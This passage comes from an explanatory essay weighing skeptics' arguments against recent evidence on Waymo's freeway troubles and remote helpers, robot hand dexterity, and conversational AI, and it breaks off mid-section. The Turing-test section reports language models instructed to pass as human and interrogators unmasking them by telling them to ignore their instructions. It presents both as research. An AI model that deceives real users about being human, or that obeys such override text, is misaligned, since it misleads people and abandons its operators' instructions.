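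A small staff can help a large fleet as long as odd situations come up one at a time in different places. A power cut, like an earthquake or a flood, puts hundreds of cars in the same odd situation at once. Human-driven cars don't have this problem, because each has its own driver. Brooks also dislikes the fix, describing it as removing a safety feature because there were too few people to support it. Waymo describes the checks as an early precaution that no longer suits the size of its fleet, and both descriptions could be true.

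### Roadworks, police cars and recalls

Waymo began offering freeway rides in California in November 2025. In May 2026, after incidents at construction zones, regulators imposed a restriction and Waymo paused its freeway rides across the country. It made corrections and gradually resumed the rides from late July. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get round highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic.

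On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Sataua). Waymo again paused freeway rides everywhere. It had been offering them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The company said the recent incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. It was still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

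Twelve years earlier, Autor had given a detour and a police officer directing traffic as his two examples of situations in which Google's car needed a person to take over. Both are difficult because the map and the lane markings show an open road, and only some cones or a patrol car show that it is closed. The corrections after May did not solve the problem, much as KataGo kept losing to new versions of the ring attack after its developers had trained it against the old one.

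The 82 percent figure covers only surface streets, so it has no bearing on the ban. Waymo says it has driven too few freeway miles for a comparison. By the rule of three, a few months without injuries on freeways would prove little about deaths, and mistakes at freeway speed can easily be fatal. The regulators did not need a crash to conclude that a car driving into closed lanes is dangerous.

Waymo has also had to recall its software several times, usually by sending the cars an update. In December 2023, two of its cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck minutes apart. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards at an angle, and the software misjudged which way the pickup would move. Later recalls followed collisions with a utility pole and with gates and chains, and another came after cars illegally passed stopped school buses. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*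 (Carscoops, 2026) reported two more, one of which had no fix yet.

The pickup truck case illustrates a drawback and an advantage of running the same program in every car. Two cars can make the same strange mistake one after the other, which two human drivers would be unlikely to do. But a successful update corrects the whole fleet, whereas when a human driver learns from an accident, other drivers usually don't.

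### Are the cars driverless?

Brooks argues that Waymo has not delivered what the industry promised. He says that when he published his predictions on 1 January 2018, people understood a self-driving car to be one that went wherever they told it to with no further human control. Waymo's cars can call on remote staff when they are stuck. Brooks says that companies don't advertise how often this happens, but that people believe it is every few miles. Waymo also pays people about $20 through an app for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger has left open.

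Brooks saw the problem up close outside his own house, when an empty Waymo coming down his steep, narrow street tried to squeeze past a stopped delivery truck with a nine-foot load sticking out at the back. He stood in front of the car and made it back away three times. Any human driver, he writes, would have seen that the truck was staying put and would have turned round. The car eventually did turn round, but so haltingly that he thought a remote worker had told it where to go. He can't know whether one had, and this is a single incident, but it shows the kind of judgment the cars may still lack.

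Waymo replies that the remote worker gives the car information about an uncommon situation, and that such help has always been part of the design. It says an outside audit found that the arrangement meets the industry's standards and that the cars count as autonomous under them. It also argues that its crash rates could not be so low unless the cars could handle most of the difficult situations that people meet. That is a good argument about dangerous situations, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car, because the car has no time to ask anybody. But the argument is poor for confusing situations, since a car can stop and wait for advice without causing a crash.

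Waymo and Brooks use different standards. Waymo compares how many people its cars hurt per mile with the figure for human drivers on the same streets. Brooks asks whether the car can do the whole job without a person. That also affects whether the business can make money, since the point of removing the driver was to save a wage. Reimer agrees with Brooks about the word "autonomous", telling Sataua "It is not autonomous driving". He also sets a higher standard for safety, and thinks the cars will have to be "magnitudes safer" than people to become widespread.

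Whether one of Brooks's predictions was right depends on the standard used. In 2018 he wrote that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even in a limited area. He now grants that Waymo's service in San Francisco "looks and feels like this", eight years early, but does not count it because there are people in the loop. However, he wrote only "driverless" in the prediction, and he distinguishes the remote workers, who give high-level instructions, from a driver who takes the wheel. The requirement for arbitrary drop-off points gives him a better defence, because he took two dozen rides in 2025 and the car rarely dropped him right at his house.

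His other forecasts hold up better. He predicted that services of this general kind would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. At the start of 2026 Waymo was in five and had promised five more that year. Even if it kept that promise, it would have to grow from ten cities to 50 in 2027 to prove him wrong.

The remote workers make little difference to the conclusion about the bakery truck. They can tell a car that a street is closed, but the car chooses the gap in oncoming traffic and makes the left turn itself. They matter much more to the argument about unusual cases, because they supply what machines were predicted to lack.

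The unusual-cases argument has failed, for injuries on the city streets that Waymo has mapped, as a claim that rare situations will always make a machine more dangerous than the average driver. It has held so far as a claim that a machine will keep needing a person's help in situations where a human driver would not. At the bank that read checks by machine, the share of checks left to typists showed how fast the software was improving. Waymo does not publish the equivalent figure, which is how often its cars request help.

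## Can robots learn to use their hands as people do?

Ma Daolin, the founder of the robotics company Qianjue, contrasts household robots with driverless cars in 中国新闻周刊's *脑子越来越聪明，手怎么还这么笨？* (2026), an article on why robots still have such clumsy hands. A driverless car senses what is around it to avoid touching it, while a robot that does chores has to press, pinch or pull things without breaking them.

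Grasping was one of Moravec's examples of a skill that is easy for people and hard for machines. Since then, programs have learned from pictures to recognise digits, faces and cyclists. Roboticists now disagree about whether a robot can also learn to use its hands from pictures or needs records of touch, which hardly exist.

### The argument from touch

In September 2025, Brooks argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that touch is essential and that the leading companies were ignoring it. Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, had just announced that it would teach its robots new skills from first-person video of people doing everyday things. Tesla had its workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they folded T-shirts and picked things up. Both companies were betting that they could train robot hands with video of human hands alone, if they had enough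 of it.

Brooks understood the appeal of having robots learn from examples, a method that had transformed speech recognition, image labelling and language processing. But he argued that engineers in all three fields had first put the signal into a suitable form, which was possible because people had long had ways to record it and send it to others.

- *Speech.* Telephone engineers had worked out which parts of a voice a listener needs in order to understand it. A speech program typically receives the sound in slices of about 25 thousandths of a second, already split into bands of frequency.
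- *Images.* Cameras exist so that people can see a scene from another place or at another time. An image program receives the dots in a grid that keeps neighbours together, and scans them with small sliding filters like LeNet's.
- *Text.* Writing already carries language to distant readers. A language model splits it into common words and parts of words, and turns each of these into a long list of numbers that reflects which others occur in similar contexts.

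Nobody has a comparable technology for recording a touch, storing it and letting another person feel it. There would also be a lot to record. The hairless skin of a human hand contains about 17,000 sensors for light touch, with about 1,000 at each fingertip. They come in four types, which differ in how quickly they adapt to pressure and how large an area they cover. Other sensors in the muscles and tendons register stretch and force. Video leaves all of this out, so Brooks concluded that the companies were collecting the wrong data, which is a very clear example of the missing-data argument.

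Brooks also thought researchers were teaching robots the wrong thing. The usual methods train a program to choose the robot's next action directly from its current sensor readings, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it as they go. He based this second point partly on his own experience and stated it more tentatively than the first. But by January 2026 he was confident that both points would hold for at least ten years, and he predicted that "Deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036."

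### Numb fingers

Brooks's most vivid evidence is two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, after an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, she fumbles in the box, fails to pick up a match that has fallen on the table, and takes about four times as long.

中国新闻周刊 describes the more extreme case of Ian Waterman, a 19-year-old Englishman. In 1971, an infection destroyed most of his fine touch below the neck and all sense of where his limbs were. His muscles still worked, and he learned to move again by watching his arms and legs, but his control got noticeably worse whenever he looked away.

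These cases show that people depend on touch, but they are weaker evidence about machines. The woman did eventually light the match, even though she had practised all her life with fingers that could feel and had only a few minutes to get used to numb ones. A reader made this point about practice in a comment under Brooks's essay, arguing that a system that learns a task without touch from the start may find other signals to use.

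Another reader mentioned Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from what factory work or nursing requires. He added that without touch nobody can reach into the inner pocket of a bag, tell the objects in it apart and pull out the right one. This is a good argument that touch sometimes matters, but it doesn't show how many jobs are like finding something in a bag rather than folding a shirt in full view.

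Language models should also make people cautious about this kind of argument. Brooks himself writes that they succeeded without any of the grounding in real-world experience that everyone had expected them to need. Researchers had seen that people rely on this grounding when they learn to speak, and wrongly assumed that machines would need it too.

### Fifteen chores

The clearest test came from Benjie Holson, who works with Brooks at Robust.AI, which makes wheeled robots for warehouses. In September 2025, his *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* challenged robot makers to get their robots to do fifteen household tasks, with a bronze, a silver and a gold task in each of five events.

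Robots could already fold towels and T-shirts, but Holson thought these tasks happened to suit them. A robot can fold a towel by opening and closing a simple gripper, a camera shows whether the grip is good, and an error of a centimetre or two does no harm. He said such robots lacked a sense of force at the wrist, control of separate fingers, touch, and fine precision. Then he looked for chores that would need these abilities. To spread peanut butter, a robot has to hold a knife firmly and press with the right force. To use a key, it has to turn the key round in its grip and fit it precisely. To peel an orange, it needs strength and precision at the fingertips.

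The rules required a single uncut video at normal speed. The robot had to work without human control and could take up to ten times as long as Holson had. He guessed that somebody's robot would get through the easiest door by December, and that hanging up a dress shirt was three to ten years away.

Holson's test was better than most in the history of AI. He named the tasks and the standard for success in advance and explained why he thought each task was hard, and no robot company helped choose them. The test's weakness is that one filmed success is enough to win.

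### How a robot learns a chore

Most of the robots that have attempted such tasks run on a vision-language-action model, a network that takes in camera images and a written instruction and puts out movements. Developers usually train it in stages:

1. They start with a network that has already learned from text and pictures on the web. It doesn't have to learn from scratch what a teapot looks like, or that people fill it with water.
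2. They add recordings of robots doing many different tasks. Each recording pairs what the cameras showed with the movement that the robot made next, and the network learns to predict the movement. Developers call these first two stages pretraining.
3. For a particular chore, a person steers the robot through the job by remote control, often hundreds of times. The network trains further on these demonstrations until it produces similar movements by itself.
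4. The robot then practises alone. Reinforcement learning makes the movements that led to success more likely, much as it did for AlphaGo's moves. At this stage the robot can become faster and more reliable than the person who steered it.

As with handwriting, nobody has to state any rules, so what matters is whether the recordings contain enough to learn from. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), by the robot-model developer Physical Intelligence, makes the same point about Moravec's paradox. Nobody posts instructions for moving your arm when you scrub a greasy pan, because everyone can do it and nobody can explain it, so a model that learns only from the web never acquires the skill. The company concludes that the paradox is really about scarce data. It agrees with Brooks that data is the problem but doesn't think the data has to include touch.

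### What Physical Intelligence's robots did

IHMC Robotics won the easiest door in mid-October, with a time of 18 seconds. On 22 December 2025, about three and a half months after Holson's challenge, Physical Intelligence published videos of eleven of the fifteen tasks. Its robots had cameras and simple grippers with two jaws. One of the eleven was the orange, which the robot peeled with a metal tool. The rules forbid tools for that task, and the company doesn't count it. So the strict total is ten:

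| Event | Done | Not done |
|---|---|---|
| Doors | Go through a self-closing pull door (gold) | Round-knob push door (bronze); self-closing push door (silver) |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt (bronze); turn a sock inside out (silver) | Hang up a dress shirt (gold) |
| Tools | Clean a window with spray and paper towels (bronze); make a peanut butter sandwich (silver); use a key (gold) | – |
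| Fingertips | Use a dog-poop bag (silver) | Roll matched socks (bronze); peel an orange without a tool (gold) |
| Wet work | Wipe a counter (bronze); clean peanut butter off the gripper (silver); wash a greasy pan (gold) | – |

The two doors missing from Physical Intelligence's results matter less than they seem to, because the pull door is the hardest of the three. A robot from another company, Sunday Robotics, rolled the socks. Physical Intelligence's robot could not do the dress shirt task because its gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve. Its key task was slightly easier than Holson's version, because the robot picked the key up from a table. In Holson's version, somebody drops the keys into the robot's hand and it may not put them down.

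The company collected less than nine hours of demonstrations for most tasks, and about eight for the sock. It left out the reinforcement learning that it uses elsewhere to make robots quicker and more reliable. On average, the robots succeeded in 52 percent of attempts and got 72 percent of the way through a task. The company gives only averages, so the success rate for the key or the sandwich could be much lower. It also trained a standard image and text model on the same tasks, without the pretraining on robots. This model never completed a task and got 9 percent of the way on average. The demonstrations alone were therefore far from enough, and most of the skill must have come from what the robots' model had already learned on other tasks.

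Holson had asked whether robots could do these tasks at all with the methods of the day, and they could do most of them, although a robot that fails about half the time would be useless in a kitchen.

### Forces that a camera can see

Holson had thought that spreading peanut butter and wiping glass required force feedback, and that handling keys and socks required a hand with many fingers. "I was wrong on all those counts," he wrote, in a passage that appears in the newsletter *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*. He told Scientific American in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that he had "wildly underestimated" what cameras and simple grippers could do. He had learned on a visit to Physical Intelligence that its robots had no force sensors.

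His explanation is that a camera on the wrist, close to the gripper, can show forces indirectly. When the gripper closes on something, its rubber bends and the object gives way too. When the robot presses a knife on a slice of bread, the knife tilts and the bread squashes. The amount of movement depends on how hard the robot is pressing, and a network can learn from enough examples to use these visual cues.

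That is a serious problem for the missing-data argument. Brooks counted the sensors in human skin and pointed out that video has nothing like them. But video can still carry information about touch, because pressure leaves visible traces. The case of the two scholars is similar, since their reasoning habits turned out to be largely present in their publications. In both cases, people judged what a record could contain by how they would have acquired the skill.

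Holson says he expected some bronze tasks to be solved within a month or two, silver and gold over the next six months, and the hardest after a year or a year and a half, though the interview's introduction says he expected the tasks to take years. By his account, he was wrong about the speed by months in most cases. He was much more wrong about the method, because he had picked the tasks expecting them to force robot makers to invent something new.

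A camera cannot capture some tasks. In 数智前线's *机器人补上“最后一厘米”，触觉的战争打响了* (2026), Zhao Haonan, chief technology officer of Qianjue, describes three weaknesses of vision. The gripper often hides the point of contact. Some important changes, such as an object just beginning to slip, may not be visible. By the time a camera shows a mistake, it may be too late to correct it. Qianjue has a stake in touch sensing, but the first weakness is hard to dispute. When Scientific American asked Holson how a robot would find keys in a pocket, he said nobody knows yet.

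### GEN-1 and π0.7

Later models succeed more often and need less training for each new task. These results come from the companies' tests of their own robots.

In April 2026 the robotics company Generalist announced GEN-1. It had pretrained the model on more than half a million hours of recordings from cheap devices that people wore while they went about their activities, and had used no robot data at that stage. After that, about one hour of robot data was enough for each task. GEN-1 succeeded 99 percent of the time on average, compared with 64 percent for the company's previous model and 19 percent for a model without pretraining. Those averages match the three tasks for which Generalist publishes separate figures:

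| Task | GEN-1 | Previous model | No pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 99% | 50% | 2% |
| Folding boxes | 99% | 81% | 13% |
| Packing phones | 99% | 62% | 42% |

GEN-1 also folded a box in about 12 seconds, while earlier models needed about 34. At 12 seconds a box, a failure rate of 1 percent means roughly three spoiled boxes an hour, which only some factories could tolerate. Generalist says that some jobs will require higher success rates, and that not every task it has tried reaches 99 percent. The tasks in the table are also repetitive and involve the same few objects, which makes them easier to perfect than a day of housework.

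GEN-1 is closer than Physical Intelligence's robots to the bet that Brooks criticised, because its pretraining data came entirely from people. But the people who wore the recording devices could feel what they were handling. Generalist contrasts their quick, fluid movements with those of someone steering a robot by remote control, who can't feel the objects. So even if no sensor measured touch, the recordings may contain its effects, such as fingers slowing down before contact or tightening when something slips.

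Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes the other model from that month, which is meant to work without separate training for each chore. Its developers labelled recordings with how fast and how well the robot had done the job. They could then train the model on clumsy attempts as well as good ones, because it learns to tell the two apart and can be prompted for a good one. π0.7 folded laundry, made espresso and built boxes as well as earlier models that the company had specially trained for each job.

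The developers also asked the robot to do tasks they had collected no demonstrations for. It made a few false starts when told to put a sweet potato in an air fryer, and did part of the job. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps. After several such sessions, the developers trained a second program to give the instructions, and the robot could then do the task without a person's help. They searched the training data for air fryers and found two recordings of a robot closing one and some material in a public dataset. So the model had combined skills from other tasks, though it needed a lot of help.

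In another experiment, π0.7 controlled a pair of heavy industrial arms, with no examples of those arms folding laundry in its training data. It folded T-shirts about as reliably as human operators who were steering the arms through the task for the first time. The operators had an average of 375 hours of practice at steering robots. The result doesn't show that the robot folds shirts as well as people do by hand, because the operators, who all knew how to fold a shirt, had to work through imprecise grippers without a sense of touch. When a skilled person does badly with a robot's hands, the hands and the missing feedback are a large part of the problem.

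Machine Heart's *How a Chinese Company Swept the Embodied Intelligence Olympics* reports that a Chinese company has since done Holson's orange, key and sock tasks, up to 35 percent faster than Physical Intelligence and with 30 percent fewer samples. In November 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's most capable robot-control model so far, with better dexterity and reliability.

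### Thirty strange homes

Holson told Scientific American that Physical Intelligence's robots might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock. In his experience, each step towards coping with new surroundings takes about ten times as much data. Brooks was harsher in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, written in the summer of 2026. He wrote that the "homes" in humanoid robot videos are film sets with wide, clear walkways and nobody around. He knows real homes through one of his former companies, which has put 55 million cleaning robots into them. In 2018 he had predicted that no laboratory would demonstrate a robot that could get around just about any American home before 2026, and he said none had yet done so.

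Figure answered part of this criticism on 17 September. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* reports that the company rented 30 homes around San Francisco and sent in its humanoid robot, running a new model, Helix 2.5, to tidy a living room, make a bed and fold towels. The robot had learned these three chores in other places, but it had never been in any of the homes, and the toys, towels and bedding were not in the data for these chores. Partly finished tasks earned no credit, so the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys, for instance, and a trial counted as a failure if a person had to step in for safety.

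Figure's robot succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56 percent, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). An otherwise identical model that had not been pretrained on recordings of people going about their lives succeeded in 9 percent. Fox's *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (2026) reports that more than 90,000 people contribute recordings every week, together adding about 35 minutes every second. At that rate, some 50,000 hours a day, Figure could match GEN-1's half a million hours in about ten days.

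The robot is slow, taking more than five minutes to fold four towels in 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). The article also describes the robot failing to pick up the last toy and trying again from another angle. Jonathan Roberts, a roboticist at the Queensland University of Technology, considers recovering from such failures the hardest part of this work, because the robot has to recognise that something has gone wrong and decide what to do about it.

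Figure's test is good evidence that a robot can apply what it has learned in an unfamiliar house, which many people had doubted. It is much weaker evidence of dexterity, because towels, toys and pillows tolerate imprecise handling, and towels were Holson's own example of something a robot can fold without a sense of touch. The robot also did three set chores, whereas Brooks's forecast was about getting around a whole house with its steps and clutter. To make a sandwich in an unfamiliar kitchen, a robot would have to combine what Figure and Physical Intelligence have shown separately, with far fewer failures than either has had.

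After a humanoid robot beat the human half-marathon record in April 2026, Brooks told Scientific American that success at one thing "fools us" into assuming that a robot is as competent in general as a person who could do it. His warning is fair, since we can't assume that a robot that can use a key can also open a jar, as a person nearly always can.

### The trouble with fingers

A robot's dexterity depends on its hand as well as its control program. The most common robot hand is still a pair of parallel jaws, a design from the mid-1960s, and one German company sells more than 1,000 varieties. Brooks writes that nobody has managed to build jointed fingers that are tough, strong and long-lasting enough for industry. Suction grippers have become much better over the past eight years, and Brooks reports that they now pick objects from jumbled piles far better than any hand with fingers.

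Engineers who build such hands say much the same. *How Atlas’ Four Finger Robot Hand Gets Superhuman Grip and Control* (Lee, 2026) quotes an article from the magazine IEEE Spectrum in which Alberto Rodriguez of Boston Dynamics calls hands "a ruthless design trade-off". Fitting the parts into the size and shape of a human hand makes a robot hand fragile or expensive, and probably both. The magazine concludes that for now such hands are good only for research and demonstrations. Holson learned this in 2008, when he worked on a robot with one hand capable of 22 separate movements and one big two-fingered gripper. The hand was so hard to control that he used the gripper for most tasks.

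These difficulties give some support to a weak form of the body argument. Physical Intelligence's robots did ten of Holson's tasks without anything like a human hand, so those tasks don't require one. The dress shirt task did depend on the size of the gripper, though not on having five fingers. But fragile fingers and wide grippers are ordinary engineering problems and give no reason to think a machine can't have the skill.

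Touch sensors are improving faster. At a robot conference in Beijing in August 2026, visitors blew gently on a feather between a robot's fingertips, and the sensors registered the change in force, 中国新闻周刊 reports. By the end of May, one Chinese manufacturer had orders for robot sensors worth more than four times its revenue from that business in all of the previous year, according to 数智前线. Recording touch on a large scale is proving harder. Mu Yao, of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, tried to build touch datasets with several institutions, was repeatedly disappointed, and turned to simulated data instead. His experience supports Brooks's claim that touch has no equivalent of the photograph or the written page.

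Figure, one of the two companies that Brooks accused of relying entirely on video, now uses touch as well. The fingertips of its latest robot can detect a force of three grams, and Figure says a camera in each palm still works when the main cameras' view is blocked, such as when the robot reaches into a cupboard. The company credited touch sensing and palm cameras for the dexterity of Helix 02, the predecessor of Helix 2.5.

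### How to judge the forecast for 2036

Holson's claim that his tasks needed force sensing or many-fingered hands has failed, because robots with neither have done several of them. Brooks's claim that learning from ordinary cameras would not give robots human dexterity has held so far, since no robot comes close to that standard.

Brooks says that the dexterity of robots in use may improve markedly over the ten years to 2036 and still be "pathetic". That word is hard to measure, so two people could look at the same robot in 2036 and disagree about whether he was right. His own examples would make better tests, such as taking a match from a box and lighting it in seven seconds, or finding the right object in a bag by feel.

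The forecast is also about robots in use, not laboratory demonstrations. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks recalls a 1987 talk about a car that drove itself on a freeway near Munich, decades before anybody could hail one. He thinks new hardware usually takes more than 20 years to spread. Holson draws a similar lesson from Waymo, whose cars were on the road in 2009 but didn't give him a ride until 2024. Even so, the results of those few months led him to cut his estimate for useful home robots from at least 15 years away to at least six, or 2032 at the earliest. That leaves little room for Brooks to be right if Holson's lower limit is accurate.

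Brooks could also be wrong about the date but right that video was not enough. This would happen if robots became as good with their hands as people by 2035, using fingertips full of sensors and large records of touch. If they did it with cameras alone, he would be wrong about both.

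## Did conversation need a body and a human life?

Robots are still clumsy with their hands, but programs with no hands or senses can now chat so well that people take them for human. Children learn to talk while handling things, in the company of people who can already talk. Many philosophers and scientists therefore concluded that a machine would need a body or a place in human society to hold a sensible conversation.

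### Descartes and the dullest people

The claim that machines cannot hold a conversation is much older than computers. In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), René Descartes asked how anyone could tell a perfect mechanical copy of a human being from a real one. He could imagine a machine that spoke when somebody touched it, asking what they wanted or crying out that they were hurting it. But he did not think it could vary its words to answer the meaning of whatever anyone said to it, as even the dullest people can.

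Descartes's explanation was an early version of the unusual-cases argument. He wrote that reason is a universal instrument that works in every kind of situation, whereas a machine needs a special arrangement of parts for each one, and in practice no machine could have enough of them. This was sensible in an age of clockwork. Turing refuted the premise about parts in 1936, when he proved that a single machine, given the right program, can do the work of any other computing machine, although nobody then had a program for conversation.

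Descartes took speech as evidence of a soul and did not think it required a body, which he considered the mechanical part of a person. Turing came closer to arguing that conversation needs a body. In a 1948 report, he called learning languages the most human thing a machine might try, but feared that it depended too much on sense organs and moving about to be feasible. Brooks quotes another passage, in which Turing says that a machine would have to "roam the countryside" to find things out for itself and would pose a serious danger to ordinary citizens.

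### The box in the pen

In 1960, Bar-Hillel turned the argument into a test with a sentence about a boy's toy box, "The box was in the pen". Grammar and a dictionary don't help a translation program choose the playpen over the writing pen, so the program seems to need a reader's knowledge of sizes.

Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" could make the choice. Some people suggested giving the machine an encyclopedia, but he replied that the number of facts people know is in a sense infinite. Anyone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, and so on.

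A program could get his example right with no idea of size by counting which words occur together, since little boys and toys turn up in the same stories as playpens. In 1972, the computer scientist Terry Winograd published a pair of sentences that suggested a better test. A well-known later example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." Here "it" is the trophy, but changing "big" to "small" makes "it" the suitcase. To get both right, a reader apparently has to know that a thing fits into a container only if it is smaller than the container.

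In 2012 Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed using such sentences, which they called Winograd schemas, as an alternative to the Turing test. The best program at a 2016 contest in New York got 58 percent right, when guessing would have got a little under half. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, recalls that AI companies either refused to take part or entered machines that performed abjectly. By 2019 language models were scoring above 90 percent, and Davis and Morgenstern later co-wrote a history of the episode, *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*.

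Part of that success came from accidental clues in the wording. In 2019 Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues built a much larger set and filtered out such clues. The best programs scored between 59 and 79 percent on it, while people scored 94 percent. Four years later GPT-4 reached 87.5 percent.

### How predicting text picks out the trophy

Language models learn by predicting text. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, did something similar by hand in 1948. He picked a word from a book, opened the book at another page, found the same word there, and wrote down the word that followed it. Then he repeated the process with that new word. The resulting text sounds faintly like English.

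Shannon's method uses only the previous word, but a modern network uses thousands of words at once. It adjusts the list of numbers that stands for each word, layer by layer, according to the other relevant words. The numbers for "pen" therefore differ between a story about a toy box and one about a letter. The network then gives every possible next word a probability. Training compares these probabilities with the word that came next and corrects the weights slightly, as it did for LeNet's digits. Nobody has to label the text, because the next word is already in it.

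To solve the trophy sentence, a program can put each candidate in place of "it" and compare the probabilities of the last word. With invented figures, they might look like this:

| Text so far | "big" | "small" |
|---|---|---|
| The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the trophy is too … | 30% | 2% |
| The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the suitcase is too … | 3% | 40% |

The trophy scores higher, 30 to 3, if the sentence ends in "big", and the suitcase scores higher, 40 to 2, if it ends in "small". In 2018, Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le of Google got about 64 percent of the schemas right with this method. A chatbot user can ask what was too big, and the program continues the text with an answer.

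No engineer told the model how big trophies are, but people often write about sofas that won't go through doors and feet that won't go into shoes. A network can't memorise all those sentences, so it predicts them better if it learns what they have in common. Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, point out that such models use none of the grammar parsers, logical formulas or stores of facts that AI researchers spent decades developing.

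Bar-Hillel was probably right that nobody could enter all the necessary facts by hand. His claim about every imaginable program failed because ordinary writing implies many facts that nobody states.

### Society, meaning and mathematics

By the time of these results, critics had arguments that also applied to machines that learn. The membership argument owes most to Collins, who counts language as knowledge that belongs to a society. People become fluent by immersion in a group, a capacity he calls "socialness". In *Artifictional Intelligence* (2018), he argued that no computer would be fluent in a natural language and pass a severe Turing test unless it was fully embedded in human society, and that gradual improvement of existing techniques would not be enough. In an interview about the book with BCS, the British professional body for computing, he said that engineers were trying to reproduce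 the brain, but that human intelligence is collective and is not located in the brain.

Collins doesn't accept the body argument, at least in its simple form. He thinks enough talk with practitioners can make a person fluent in the language of a trade they have never practised, and he tested this on himself. In 2006, after many years among physicists who study gravitational waves, he and one of the physicists answered written questions about the subject. Nine other specialists compared the answers. Seven could not decide which were the physicist's, and two mistook Collins's for the physicist's.

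The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a different objection in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define meaning as the relation between the form of an utterance (its marks or sounds) and what the speaker intends by it, which usually concerns something outside language. They argue that a system trained only on form can't learn meaning, because its training data contains only one side of this relation.

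They illustrate this with a very clever octopus. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. The octopus listens in, learns the patterns, then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. Its small talk is convincing. But when the other islander writes that an angry bear is attacking and asks how to fight it off with some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

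The entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith rely on mathematics. Their argument in *There Is No Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), which they later expanded into a book, runs roughly as follows:

1. A computer can imitate a process only by means of a mathematical model of it.
2. Nobody can write down such a model for human conversation.
3. A machine can learn a model from examples only if they represent the cases it will meet. Conversations have no stable pattern to sample, because what a remark means depends on the speakers' aims, history and surroundings, and each remark changes the situation.
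4. So no machine can master conversation in its full generality, though one may cope in a narrow setting such as booking a table.

The third step requires too much. A machine might well need a faithful model of a particular person and the situation to predict exactly what that person will say next, but to keep up its side of a conversation it needs only a reply that makes sense, and there are usually many of those. People also learn to converse from nothing but past conversations.

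### A Turing test with nearly 500 people

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists then both at the University of California San Diego, released the first results of their Turing test in 2025. The published version, Jones and Bergen (2026), *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, adds a longer experiment. Each game follows Turing's imitation game, with an interrogator questioning a person and a program side by side on a split screen. The program passes if interrogators can do no better than guess which is which.

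Each game in the original experiments lasted five minutes. The 284 participants, a mix of students and paid online workers, played 1,023 games. Jones and Bergen gave some of the programs only background information and a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. They told others to also adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot with hand-written rules, to check that the interrogators could spot a weak program. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogators took the program for the human.

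| Program | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | – |

A score of 50 percent could mean either that a program imitates humans perfectly or that the interrogators weren't trying. GPT-4.5's 73 percent is less ambiguous, because interrogators guessing at random would have picked it only about half the time. The interrogators were using some idea of what a human sounds like, and GPT-4.5 fitted it better than the humans did.

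The five-minute games had a median of eight messages. Games in the longer experiment, with another 205 people, had nearly three times as many. Both models passed again, though GPT-5's lead over the humans was only just statistically significant. The interrogators were also ordinary people with no practice, no feedback between games and no reward for being right. Jones and Bergen say that experts, or people with more at stake, might do better. In earlier three-party tests with older models, people picked out the machine more than 90 percent of the time.

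The interrogators' questions bear on the body argument. Asking about the weather or human experiences was among the least effective ways to find the person. Jones and Bergen suggest this is because people have written so much about being in love or feeling the wind on their faces. Interrogators did best when they typed nonsense or told the other side to ignore its instructions. Few tried this, and those who did may have been better interrogators, but the result suggests that the models coped less well with "whatever anyone said" than Descartes's dullest people would.

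The persona made a large difference, and its instructions contained part of the skill, because somebody had worked out what sort of person would be convincing. Jones and Bergen answer, correctly, that every program needs instructions of some kind. But Bergen concedes in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models, though they can appear human, may be less able "to figure out what it would take to appear human-like."

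### Passing as a Finn

A test in Finland removed most of that help. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) described their experiment to a language model, asked it for a suitable prompt, and gave that prompt to ChatGPT 5.2, adding only an instruction to match the length of the human's answers. They build on Collins's imitation games, in which members of one social group try to pass as members of another, and they regard the Turing test as a test of credible membership.

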